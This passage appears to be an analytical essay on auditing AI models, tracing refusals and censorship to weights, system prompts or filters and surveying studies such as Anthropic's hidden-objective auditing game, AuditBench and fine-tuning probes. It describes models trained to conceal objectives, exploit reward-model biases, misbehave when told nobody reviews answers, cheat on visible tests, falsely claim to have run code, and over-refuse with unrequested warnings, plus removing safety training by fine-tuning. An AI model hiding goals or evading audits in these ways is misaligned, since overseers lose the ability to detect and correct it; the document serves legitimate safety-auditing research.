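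They also ran prompts on the weights of other models. They had collected 10,030 English prompts, from social media posts and generated questions, that R1 censored but that OpenAI's and Meta's models did not treat as harmful. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked prompts that R1 censored, but a drop that large is hard to explain by selection alone.

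Their most direct evidence about training comes from a small Qwen model they trained themselves, using 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers added, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also censored sensitive topics that the added answers had not mentioned. This doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained R1, but it shows that a small amount of training data can create a limit, and that the limit can extend to topics the data doesn't cover.

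Other groups have made the opposite change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how researchers trained R1 further on factual answers to the questions it had suppressed. The resulting versions refused fewer political questions and could still reason. Together, these experiments are good evidence that R1's censorship is in its weights.

#### Refusals and slanted answers

Counting only refusals can miss most of a model's censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine open-weight models, including four from Qwen and a small one from DeepSeek. He wrote 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and paired each with a Western parallel, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. Another 16 prompts in Chinese covered the more hostile phrasings. He counted refusals and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the remaining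 answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda). The Qwen models scored as follows on the Chinese prompts.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models were the most restricted of the four by Frank's slant score, but an auditor counting refusals would conclude that Alibaba had lifted the restrictions by 2026. Every model scored about 1 on the Western parallels, so the slant was specific to the subject.

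The samples are tiny, and one AI model gave all the slant scores. On a related task, AI judges agreed with human raters only a little over half the time when they had to choose among eight categories. The human check is more reassuring, because two people who read 128 Chinese-language answers from four of the models agreed fairly well on which ones were propaganda. The first reviewer put 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in that category. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, produced none, and 88% of its answers were accurate. This difference shows that a Chinese model need not answer with propaganda.

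Differences in scoring rule and language may also explain why the two studies appear to conflict. The small DeepSeek model in Frank's test appears to be one of the six that Naseh and colleagues tested. They found it censored 0.29% of English prompts. In Frank's study it refused none of the English prompts, but the human reviewer classed 78% of its Chinese answers as propaganda. An auditor who checked only for stock replies in English could therefore have passed this model despite the slant in its Chinese answers.

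Running the weights without a filter rules out the filter as the source of a slant, but it doesn't show that the slant is fixed. To find out, an auditor would still have to try system prompts that ask for the account a foreign historian would give, and see whether the model complies.

### Experiments with and without a system prompt

Published comparisons suggest that changing a model's configuration affects some behaviours much more than others. *MinorBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse questions that are unsuitable for children. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them with no child-safety rules in its system prompt, and 97.0% with explicit rules. An operator running a homework service with that model would control this behaviour almost completely. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, refused much less consistently even under the stronger prompts.

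The experiment closest to the grid is in Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt across eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. They wrote each aim at three levels of clarity, with three wordings apiece, and ran the prompts on 13 models.

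A rise in refusals can mean two things. The model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply have become readier to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these with *signal detection theory*, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones it refuses by mistake. With *z* converting each share into a position on the normal curve,

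d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

Here d′ measures how well refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, *c* (unrelated to the *c* for configuration above), is lower when the model refuses more readily.

System prompts mostly moved the criterion. It averaged 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% of safe ones. An operator who writes a stricter prompt can therefore expect to lose some harmless answers, and one who loosens a prompt to remove an annoying refusal may also lose a few useful ones.

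The choice of model affected the criterion more than the aim of the prompt did. On a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for once the others are set aside, the model scored 0.94 and the aim scored 0.29. The 13 models ranged from a very small one to the most capable commercial systems, so large differences between them were almost guaranteed, and the 0.94 is not a general estimate of how much behaviour training fixes. None of the eight aims was to forbid refusals outright, and even the prompts to answer asked for direct answers only when safe, so the study probably understates what an operator could change. The three commercial models also answered only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal analysis.

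*PsychoSafe* (2026) varies both the prompt and the weights, in a small version of the full grid. It compares a base model with a copy further trained in psychologically informed refusals, testing each with no system prompt, a generic one and a safety prompt. The safety prompt raised the base model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. The further-trained copy refused between 3.6% and 9.2% of safe requests across the three prompts. In this test, the prompt affected needless refusals much more in the base model than in the further-trained copy.

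### Configurations nobody tried

An auditor using the grid can prove that a behaviour is a default by finding one system prompt that switches it off. The grid can't prove that a behaviour is fixed, because the definition of "fixed" covers every possible configuration and an auditor tries only some of them. Testing more configurations can widen the measured range but never narrow it.

*PersistBench* (2026), which studies how models misuse stored memories about a user, repeated a sample of 50 tests with system prompts in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The failures persisted under all three. This was a sensible way to check whether the results depended on one general-purpose prompt, but the range of prompts was too small to show that an operator can't prevent the failures. An auditor would also have to try a prompt that explicitly tells the model when to ignore its memories.

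Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *OffTopicEval* (2025) split one system prompt into eight paragraphs, added them one at a time, and measured how often each model refused questions outside its assigned job. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of them with the first paragraph alone, 75% with six and 71% with all eight. An auditor who tried only the one-paragraph version could have concluded that the model was naturally willing to answer off-topic questions.

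The language of a request is another setting that a test can easily leave out. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A bank in Madrid could test the model thoroughly in Spanish and miss the higher rate of agreement that a Chinese-speaking customer would encounter.

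The effect of a safety prompt can also depend on the form of the task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how the same models behave when they answer questions about a picture and when they point to something in it. With a safety prompt, Qwen3-VL refused up to 43.7% of harmless questions, but its refusal rate on harmless pointing tasks barely changed. An operator that tests its assistant in a chat window and then deploys it to mark up images has tested a different configuration from the one it deployed.

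An auditor can't check every combination of settings. An operator with five optional tools, three temperature settings, four system prompts and two languages has 2⁵ × 3 × 4 × 2 = 768 configurations, and testing one behaviour with 200 prompts in each would produce 153,600 answers. Software can collect that many (Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million), but people can't mark them all, and an AI judge makes errors of its own.

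Searching for a configuration that breaks the pattern makes more sense. If a refusal persists across the four basic prompts, the auditor can explain the operator's legitimate purpose, make the instruction more explicit, add an example of the wanted answer, switch the language, and turn the tools on and off. A refusal that persists through several days of determined attempts to remove it is much more likely to be fixed by training than one that persisted through only four prompts. The auditor should also test with the operator's full system prompt, since that is the one customers will use the model with. Even a thorough search can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger, and its results apply only to the model as it was when tested.

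### Instructions the model fails to follow

A behaviour can also persist despite an instruction to change it because the model follows the instruction badly. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models often overlook relevant rules in a system prompt, or fail to resolve a conflict between the prompt and the user. Newer reasoning models did better, though unevenly.

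A craft museum's assistant might keep adding safety warnings to its instructions for cutting linoleum, despite an instruction to leave them out halfway down the second page of its three-page system prompt. The staff might conclude that the developer fixed this behaviour in training. They may be right, but the model may instead have failed to follow the instruction because it was one sentence in a long prompt.

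The museum can find out by using that sentence alone as the system prompt. If the warnings stop, they were a default and the long prompt was the problem. If they continue, the staff can try an instruction of the same form on something no developer would have reason to protect, such as telling the model to leave out its cheerful closing line. If the model drops the closing line but keeps the warnings, it is probably following a trained safety rule. If it keeps both, it is bad at leaving things out, and a better-written prompt or a more capable model may fix this.

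## The view that auditors need the weights and the training records

On this view, sending prompts to a model can show what it does but seldom why, so an auditor who wants to know which behaviours came from training needs both the developer's training records and *white-box access*, the ability to inspect or modify the model's weights and internal activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out an early version of the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

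### The case for looking inside

The same answer can have several causes, and Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. The crime publisher could separate the two only because a second host ran the same weights without the filter. Asking the model why it refused won't establish the cause, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. A developer that knows what the tests contain can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

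Comparing a model with its competitors helps a little. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a black-box method that measures how far one model's answers on a subject deviate from those of its peers, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A large gap suggests that the provider did something the others didn't. But the result depends on which peers the auditor picks, and the method can only confirm suspected behaviours, not find unknown ones. Models from different companies also differ in their pre-training text, later training and filters, so the gap could come from any of these.

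A cleaner comparison uses the same model before and after one stage of its training. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, as they go. If w*ₖ* stands for the weights after stage *k*, the effect of that stage on a behaviour is

Δ*ₖ*(b, c) = p(b | w*ₖ*, c) − p(b | w*ₖ*₋₁, c).

This is the weight swap from the configuration grid, using an earlier copy of the same model instead of a different model. Everything except stage *k* stays the same.

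Suppose a veterinary practice's AI assistant refuses to discuss doses of a euthanasia drug. The developer lets an auditor send 200 prompts to three checkpoints with the filters off. The table shows invented figures for how many answers were refusals.

| Checkpoint | Neutral system prompt | System prompt that permits the topic |
|---|---|---|
| After training to follow instructions | 8 | 6 |
| After training on human ratings | 22 | 9 |
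| After safety training | 188 | 181 |

Under the permissive prompt, safety training raised refusals from 9 to 181 out of 200, an increase of 86 percentage points. That stage therefore produced the refusal, and the practice probably can't remove it with an instruction. Training on ratings had added a slight reluctance, but the permissive prompt removed most of it, so that reluctance was a default. The practice could not have learned which stage was responsible by testing the finished model.

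Each Δ measures what a stage did given the stages before it, so it doesn't show that the stage alone was responsible for the change. Safety training, for example, might have had less effect on a model that had skipped the ratings stage. The table leaves out the pre-trained model because a model that merely continues text doesn't refuse requests in the ordinary sense.

### What each kind of access adds

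Casper and colleagues distinguish between black-box, grey-box (partial) and white-box access. They add their own category, *outside-the-box access*, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Finer divisions help when tracing behaviour to training.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and read answers | How often a behaviour occurs and which settings change it |
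| Activations | Read or alter the numbers the model computes as it answers | Which internal concepts accompany a behaviour, and whether altering them alters it |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | Whether the model lacks an ability or merely holds it back |
| Earlier checkpoints | Send the same prompts to the model as it was before a stage | Which stage introduced the behaviour |
| Training data and records | Search the data; read the methods, code and internal test results | Which examples or decisions may have caused the behaviour, and whether the developer meant it |

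Activations can sometimes support a conclusion that sampling can't, namely that a model lacks a certain behaviour. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Even after thousands of even-handed answers, the model might pander in the next one. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if the model's activations didn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones at all, because the model couldn't then adjust its answers to that difference.

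Fine-tuning helps distinguish a constraint from an inability, which the two basic comparisons couldn't do. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. That few examples can hardly have taught the models the subject, so they must already have had the ability. If a model starts writing competent summaries of papers on anthrax after a little fine-tuning, its earlier refusals were probably due to a constraint.

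Developers have a serious objection, which is that giving auditors access could lead to leaks. A stolen copy of the weights would expose the developer's trade secrets and might let criminals use the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection. A developer could let auditors run their analyses through an interface on its own servers, so the weights never leave. It could bring auditors to a secure room on site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. It could also bind auditors to confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

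Others doubt that this access is worth the trouble. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice and partly because it carries less risk than stronger access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more, and several experiments relevant to that question have had mixed results.

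### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers test auditors on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a behaviour that the researchers know and the auditors don't. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers built such a model and four teams investigated it without knowing how it had been trained.

The planted objective concerned *reward models*, AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The builders invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five too. The builders concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high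 scores from reward models, because the 52 behaviours had nothing else in common than that reward models supposedly scored them highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data. After an open investigation, Anthropic told them about one of the model's odd habits and asked them to identify its root cause and any other bad behaviour with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

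The successful teams all found the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes, and they could then read the full list of mistakes there or ask the model for it. Before that, they had tried a range of techniques. Some asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some wrote the opening words of what looked like a private note and let the model finish it, which occasionally produced a remark about not mentioning reward models.

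The fastest team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one linked to training documents about reward models. One researcher did this in 90 minutes.

Anthropic then tried an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning to the same sentence. It found the same documents just as well, so the autoencoder's result was weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appeared. The autoencoder did better on a harder problem, where the auditor starts from a recipe for a chocolate omelette and wants to know why it contains chocolate. Searching the data for similar text only turns up more recipes, but some of the features active while the model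 wrote the recipe were about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they caused the model to include the chocolate.

The game is good evidence that training data can help an auditor explain a behaviour, but it is only one game with four teams. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to one small, telltale set of documents. The imaginary epidemiologist's refusal, for example, would have come from many training examples, none of them odd on its own.

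Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to hide its objective, their black-box attempts to extract that objective almost never worked. They also applied a sparse autoencoder that had not been fitted to this model. One of its features became active both when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding pointless decimal places or recommending a film, and when it processed the training documents about those biases. The feature also responds to chemistry terms, and the researchers can't say whether an auditing team would have noticed it, because they didn't run an auditing game.

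### AuditBench

A test with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in particular situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made four versions of each behaviour, because how a model learns a behaviour might affect how easily an auditor can find it. Half the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

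An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations. In every run it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if a judge model marked any of them correct.

| What the agent had besides chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
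|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with an auxiliary model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of those three tools without the auxiliary model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
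| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In *text completion*, the agent gives the model raw text without the usual conversation format and lets it continue. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. On its own, an agent made little use of these tools, and in two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, it never used it. The auxiliary model solved this problem by writing a varied set of prompts, running them all and returning the results.

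*Honesty steering* alters the activations in a direction that the researchers associate with honest answers. It did worst of the white-box tools because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse on average than plain chat.

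This is a problem for the view that an audit needs the weights. The researchers had planted something in every model and gave the agent tools that could read its activations, yet the agent did better with tools that only used outputs. If the result held for commercial models, a developer could reasonably refuse to take on the security risk of white-box audits and offer auditors a better way to send prompts instead. Auditors would still need more than an ordinary chat interface, which doesn't allow text completion or prefilling.

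A success rate of 58% with ten guesses isn't reassuring either. An operator that commissioned such an audit would receive a list of ten possible hidden behaviours, with a little over an even chance that the real one was on it.

### Replies to AuditBench

The black-box tools' lead depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in more than 80% of runs, which makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own habits is likely to write more of them. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Developers mostly train refusals with examples and ratings, so this harder group may be closer to what an operator faces. If so, AuditBench gives no strong reason to prefer either kind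 of tool.

A defender of white-box access can also blame the agent rather than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have done better, as the researcher in Anthropic's game did. This argument is only partly convincing, because the agent's failure to use evidence also limited the black-box tools until someone built an auxiliary model to help.

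I think the best reply is that AuditBench tested only one kind of internal access.

The white-box tools all read or altered activations. The agent never fine-tuned a model, compared one with the original Llama or searched the training data, which made the difference between winning and losing in Anthropic's game.

#### Do model organisms resemble ordinary models?

AuditBench's results also matter less if its models are unlike the ones operators use, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately trained in each behaviour separately, and earlier research had found that such narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of a model. A behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be harder to find. But this doesn't strengthen the case for white-box tools, since easily readable changes should have made the behaviours easier to find with them.

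Other evidence suggests that poorly made model organisms can put white-box tools at a disadvantage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms, small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their conversation scores were 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's, at 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable.

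The researchers then retrained the organisms on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that did less damage. They also tested the *logit lens*, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Its recovery of the hidden rule improved most in the organisms whose general abilities had improved most. AuditBench found the logit lens nearly useless, and damage to the models may be part of the reason, though Wang and colleagues have shown only a correlation.

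They later built medical organisms with biases about a patient's race, age or sex, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Black-box auditing worked best on organisms that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. More realistic organisms did not always leave clearer traces. Among those with the race bias, a white-box tool revealed more about the ones that had kept more medical knowledge, but among those with the sex bias, it revealed less about the ones that had kept more conversational ability. An auditor therefore can't adjust AuditBench's percentages by a fixed amount to apply them to a commercial model.

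### Comparing two models with an automated agent

An auditor with two checkpoints still has to decide which prompts to test them with. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models, and looks for consistent differences using only their outputs. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran 50 investigations of up to ten turns for each pair of models, with different starting points.

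The agent found differences between real models that an operator might want to know about. When someone asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for instructions for serious violence, it often added a suicide helpline to its refusal, even though nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro gave a short refusal and offered the helpline only when self-harm came up. An operator who switched from one to the other could have taken weeks to notice this by chance.

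The researchers tested the agent on cases where they knew the answer. When the two models were the same, it seldom reported a difference. When the change was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than an agent that saw only one model. It was better at identifying what had changed than at working out which prompts triggered the change. In one test, a model used a different indentation style for code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but missed the connection to animals, so an operator would have known about the behaviour but not how to avoid it.

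The agent did worse on a model organism, a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. When the agent compared this model with the original, it found several differences that seemed real, including shorter answers and less formatting, but not the planted one. Google DeepMind attributes this to the organism, which had changed in so many other ways that the intended behaviour was not the most noticeable. That is plausible, but ordinary training also changes many things at once, so an auditor looking for one particular constraint would have the same trouble.

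Some of these tests also show that the agent cannot always identify the cause of a difference. To create known differences, the researchers took two copies of a model with the same weights and gave one a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French to short prompts. The agent correctly reported that one copy replied in French, but it could not have determined from the outputs whether training or a hidden prompt was responsible. To attribute a difference to training, an auditor needs either the developer's assurance that only the weights differ or a way to check this.

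Google DeepMind suggests using the agent to compare checkpoints and to find the side effects of training on a particular dataset. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights for this. A developer could run both checkpoints on its own servers with the filters off and let the auditor send prompts, which would leak much less information than full white-box access. For many questions about where a behaviour came from, an earlier version of the model is the hard thing to get, and an auditor can learn a lot from its outputs alone.

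### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Any method based on prompts can miss conditional behaviours, because the auditor may never find the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to avoid this problem by training the model instead of questioning it. They reason that a model that already has a tendency, even one confined to rare situations, should need only a little training to show it everywhere, while a model without the tendency has to learn it from scratch.

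The auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Train the model on them for about 100 steps, but let the training change only a random fraction *f* of the adjustable numbers.
3. Have a judge model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the adjustable numbers free to change, and divide the first score by the second.
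5. Do the same with a model that is thought not to have the behaviour, or with examples of unrelated behaviours.

The ratio in the fourth step is *e*(*f*)/*e*(1), where *e*(*f*) is the score after training a fraction *f*. The researchers call this ratio *recovered elicitability*. A ratio near 1 means that the small amount of training worked about as well as full training. The test can't distinguish between models if *f* is so small that none of them learns anything, or so large that they all learn the behaviour.

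Kane and colleagues first trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. For instance, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious safety warnings. Each had a control model that never misbehaved. Ten black-box attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, couldn't distinguish the five from their controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning could distinguish them, in most cases with between 3% and 10% of the parameters trainable.

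They then turned to AuditBench, using versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nearly every tool had failed against this combination in the main AuditBench experiment, which used a different base model. They screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when prompted with its trigger. For each, they wrote 200 examples of a behaviour related to, but different from, the hidden one. For the model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, for instance, the example answers dismissed safety checks inside AI companies and urged rapid deployment. All seven picked up the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the numbers were free to change.

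Seven out of seven is impressive, but the screening made it easier. The six models left out include those with flattery, self-promotion and the secret preference for Russia, which are the sort of subtle slants an agency might worry about. Also, because the test uses related examples, a positive result shows that the model has some tendency related to them, but not exactly what it is.

The method has also worked on behaviour that no researcher planted, which answers some of the doubts about model organisms. Another group's large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers free to change, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after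 several turns of conversation, also learned to do so with a smaller fraction of the numbers free to change than two other models needed.

However, an auditor must know what to look for, because the method starts with examples of the suspected behaviour. The method doesn't identify the trigger, so an operator would learn that a model has a hidden behaviour but not which customers will see it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other auditing methods in realistic conditions. The largest model they tested had 35 billion parameters.

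The method has one clear advantage over prompting for tracing where a behaviour came from. The auditor works directly on the weights, with no filter or operator's system prompt in the way, so a well-controlled positive result shows that the tendency is in the weights. The method could also come to pose less of a security risk. Some developers already let customers fine-tune models through an interface, and Kane and colleagues think these interfaces could be modified to support the method without the developer handing over the weights.

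### Finding a behaviour and tracing it

Anthropic's game and AuditBench set their auditors different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about internal access. AuditBench asked the agent to find a behaviour. It didn't ask where the behaviour came from, and the answer would have been the same for all 56 models. In Anthropic's game, the organisers told the teams about one of the odd behaviours, and the teams had to explain it. It is quite possible that good prompting is the best way to find behaviours and that training records are the best way to explain them.

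An operator usually starts with the second problem. The CDC's staff already knew that Claude had refused their prompts. They needed to know which layer had caused the refusals so that they could decide whether to rewrite the system prompt, ask for a change to a filter or ask for a different model.

Tracing a refusal like that takes several steps, and each needs different access. The auditor would first run the prompts with the filters and hidden prompts switched off. If the refusals stopped, the weights alone weren't producing them, and the audit could end there. If the refusals continued, even with permissive system prompts, the auditor would send the same prompts to earlier checkpoints to find the training stage that introduced them. A search of that stage's data might reveal likely causes, such as a batch of examples in which every mention of a pathogen led to a refusal.

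Even then the auditor would only suspect that those examples caused the refusals. The most direct way to confirm it is to repeat the training stage without them and see whether the refusals disappear. This could be very expensive for a large model, though the developer might try it on a smaller one. Naseh and colleagues did the reverse with a small Qwen model, adding a few censored answers to its training. Switching features on and off, as Anthropic did with the chocolate recipes, costs less but shows only which internal concept drives the behaviour, not necessarily which data put it there. Neither test shows whether the developer wanted the refusals. To find that out, the auditor needs the instructions the developer gave to its raters and staff.

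Many operators could stop after the first step. If the CDC had learned that a filter was responsible, it would not have needed the training data. The first step requires only a developer willing to switch off its safeguards for a trusted auditor, not access to the weights. The full set of records matters more when the operator suspects a deliberate slant, or when the developer says a refusal is an accident and the operator wants to know how far it extends.

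### What would show that internal access is worth its cost

A fair test would ask auditors to distinguish behaviours fixed by training from those fixed by the operator. The organisers would prepare models in which some refusals came from training, some from a hidden prompt and some from a filter, along with some models with nothing planted. They would check, as Wang and colleagues recommend, that the trained models otherwise behaved like ordinary ones. Teams would have equal time and money but different access. One would have the best black-box tools, including an auxiliary model, and the others would also have activations, fine-tuning, earlier checkpoints or training data. Each team would give a single answer for each model, naming the behaviour, whether it came from the weights, the prompt or the filter, and, if it came from the weights, the stage of training that produced it.

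Suppose the black-box team named the right layer for 50 refusals out of 100 and the team with checkpoints named it for 85, with no more false alarms on the clean models. Developers would then find it hard to argue that outside testing was enough. If both teams scored about 55, the security risk of giving more access would be hard to justify. Each kind of access would need its own score, because letting an auditor send prompts to an old checkpoint exposes far less than letting one copy the weights.

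Developers could also supply test cases from their own past mistakes, which would avoid the doubts about model organisms. OpenAI, for example, could give auditors the versions of GPT-4o from before and after the update that made it too flattering, without telling them which was which. A team with access only to the outputs should find the flattery. If only the teams with training records could trace it to the feedback weighting that OpenAI blamed, that would be direct evidence that the records are useful.

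## The view that the supplier must be trusted or dropped

In February 2026 the US Department of War decided to stop using Claude because it no longer trusted Anthropic. The documents justifying the decision did not discuss whether testing the model could have settled the department's doubts. An operator who reasons this way thinks that nobody can check a model well enough to stake lives on the result, so the operator must either trust the company that trained the model or buy from another one.

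### Why an operator might skip the audit

A cautious operator can point out that developers' disclosures, outside tests and internal access can all miss a hidden behaviour. An army also can't rehearse combat thousands of times under realistic conditions, and combat is where a hidden refusal would do the most harm.

Even a perfect audit would go out of date. The developer will train a new version, and the operator will then have to audit again or keep using the old one.

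An operator does not normally have to prove its suspicions before dropping a supplier. A bank that doubts a security firm can hire another without showing that the guards were planning a robbery. If several firms offer similar models, changing supplier may cost less than investigating one.

The argument is more persuasive when the supplier has strong views about the operator's work and also trains values into its models. On 12 March Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, objected to policy preferences "baked into the model". Anthropic's constitution gives his objection some support, but it may not fully apply to Claude Gov, and a company can oppose mass surveillance without training a model to refuse to help with it. Whether Claude Gov had such preferences depended on its weights, and an operator who drops the supplier does so before finding out.

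### How the department came to drop Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic that it must allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

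On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

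Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no statutory basis for doing so. The department issued the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

Michael had set out the reasons a day earlier in a four-page memorandum. Some of them concerned the technology:

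- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought that someone had crossed one of its red lines.
- Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.
- The model was a black box, so Anthropic could make an unapproved change that the department would struggle to detect.

The rest concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that its terms restricted the department beyond what the law required and so gave the company an "operational veto". He said Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract allowed. He concluded that these actions had turned a manageable technical and business negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

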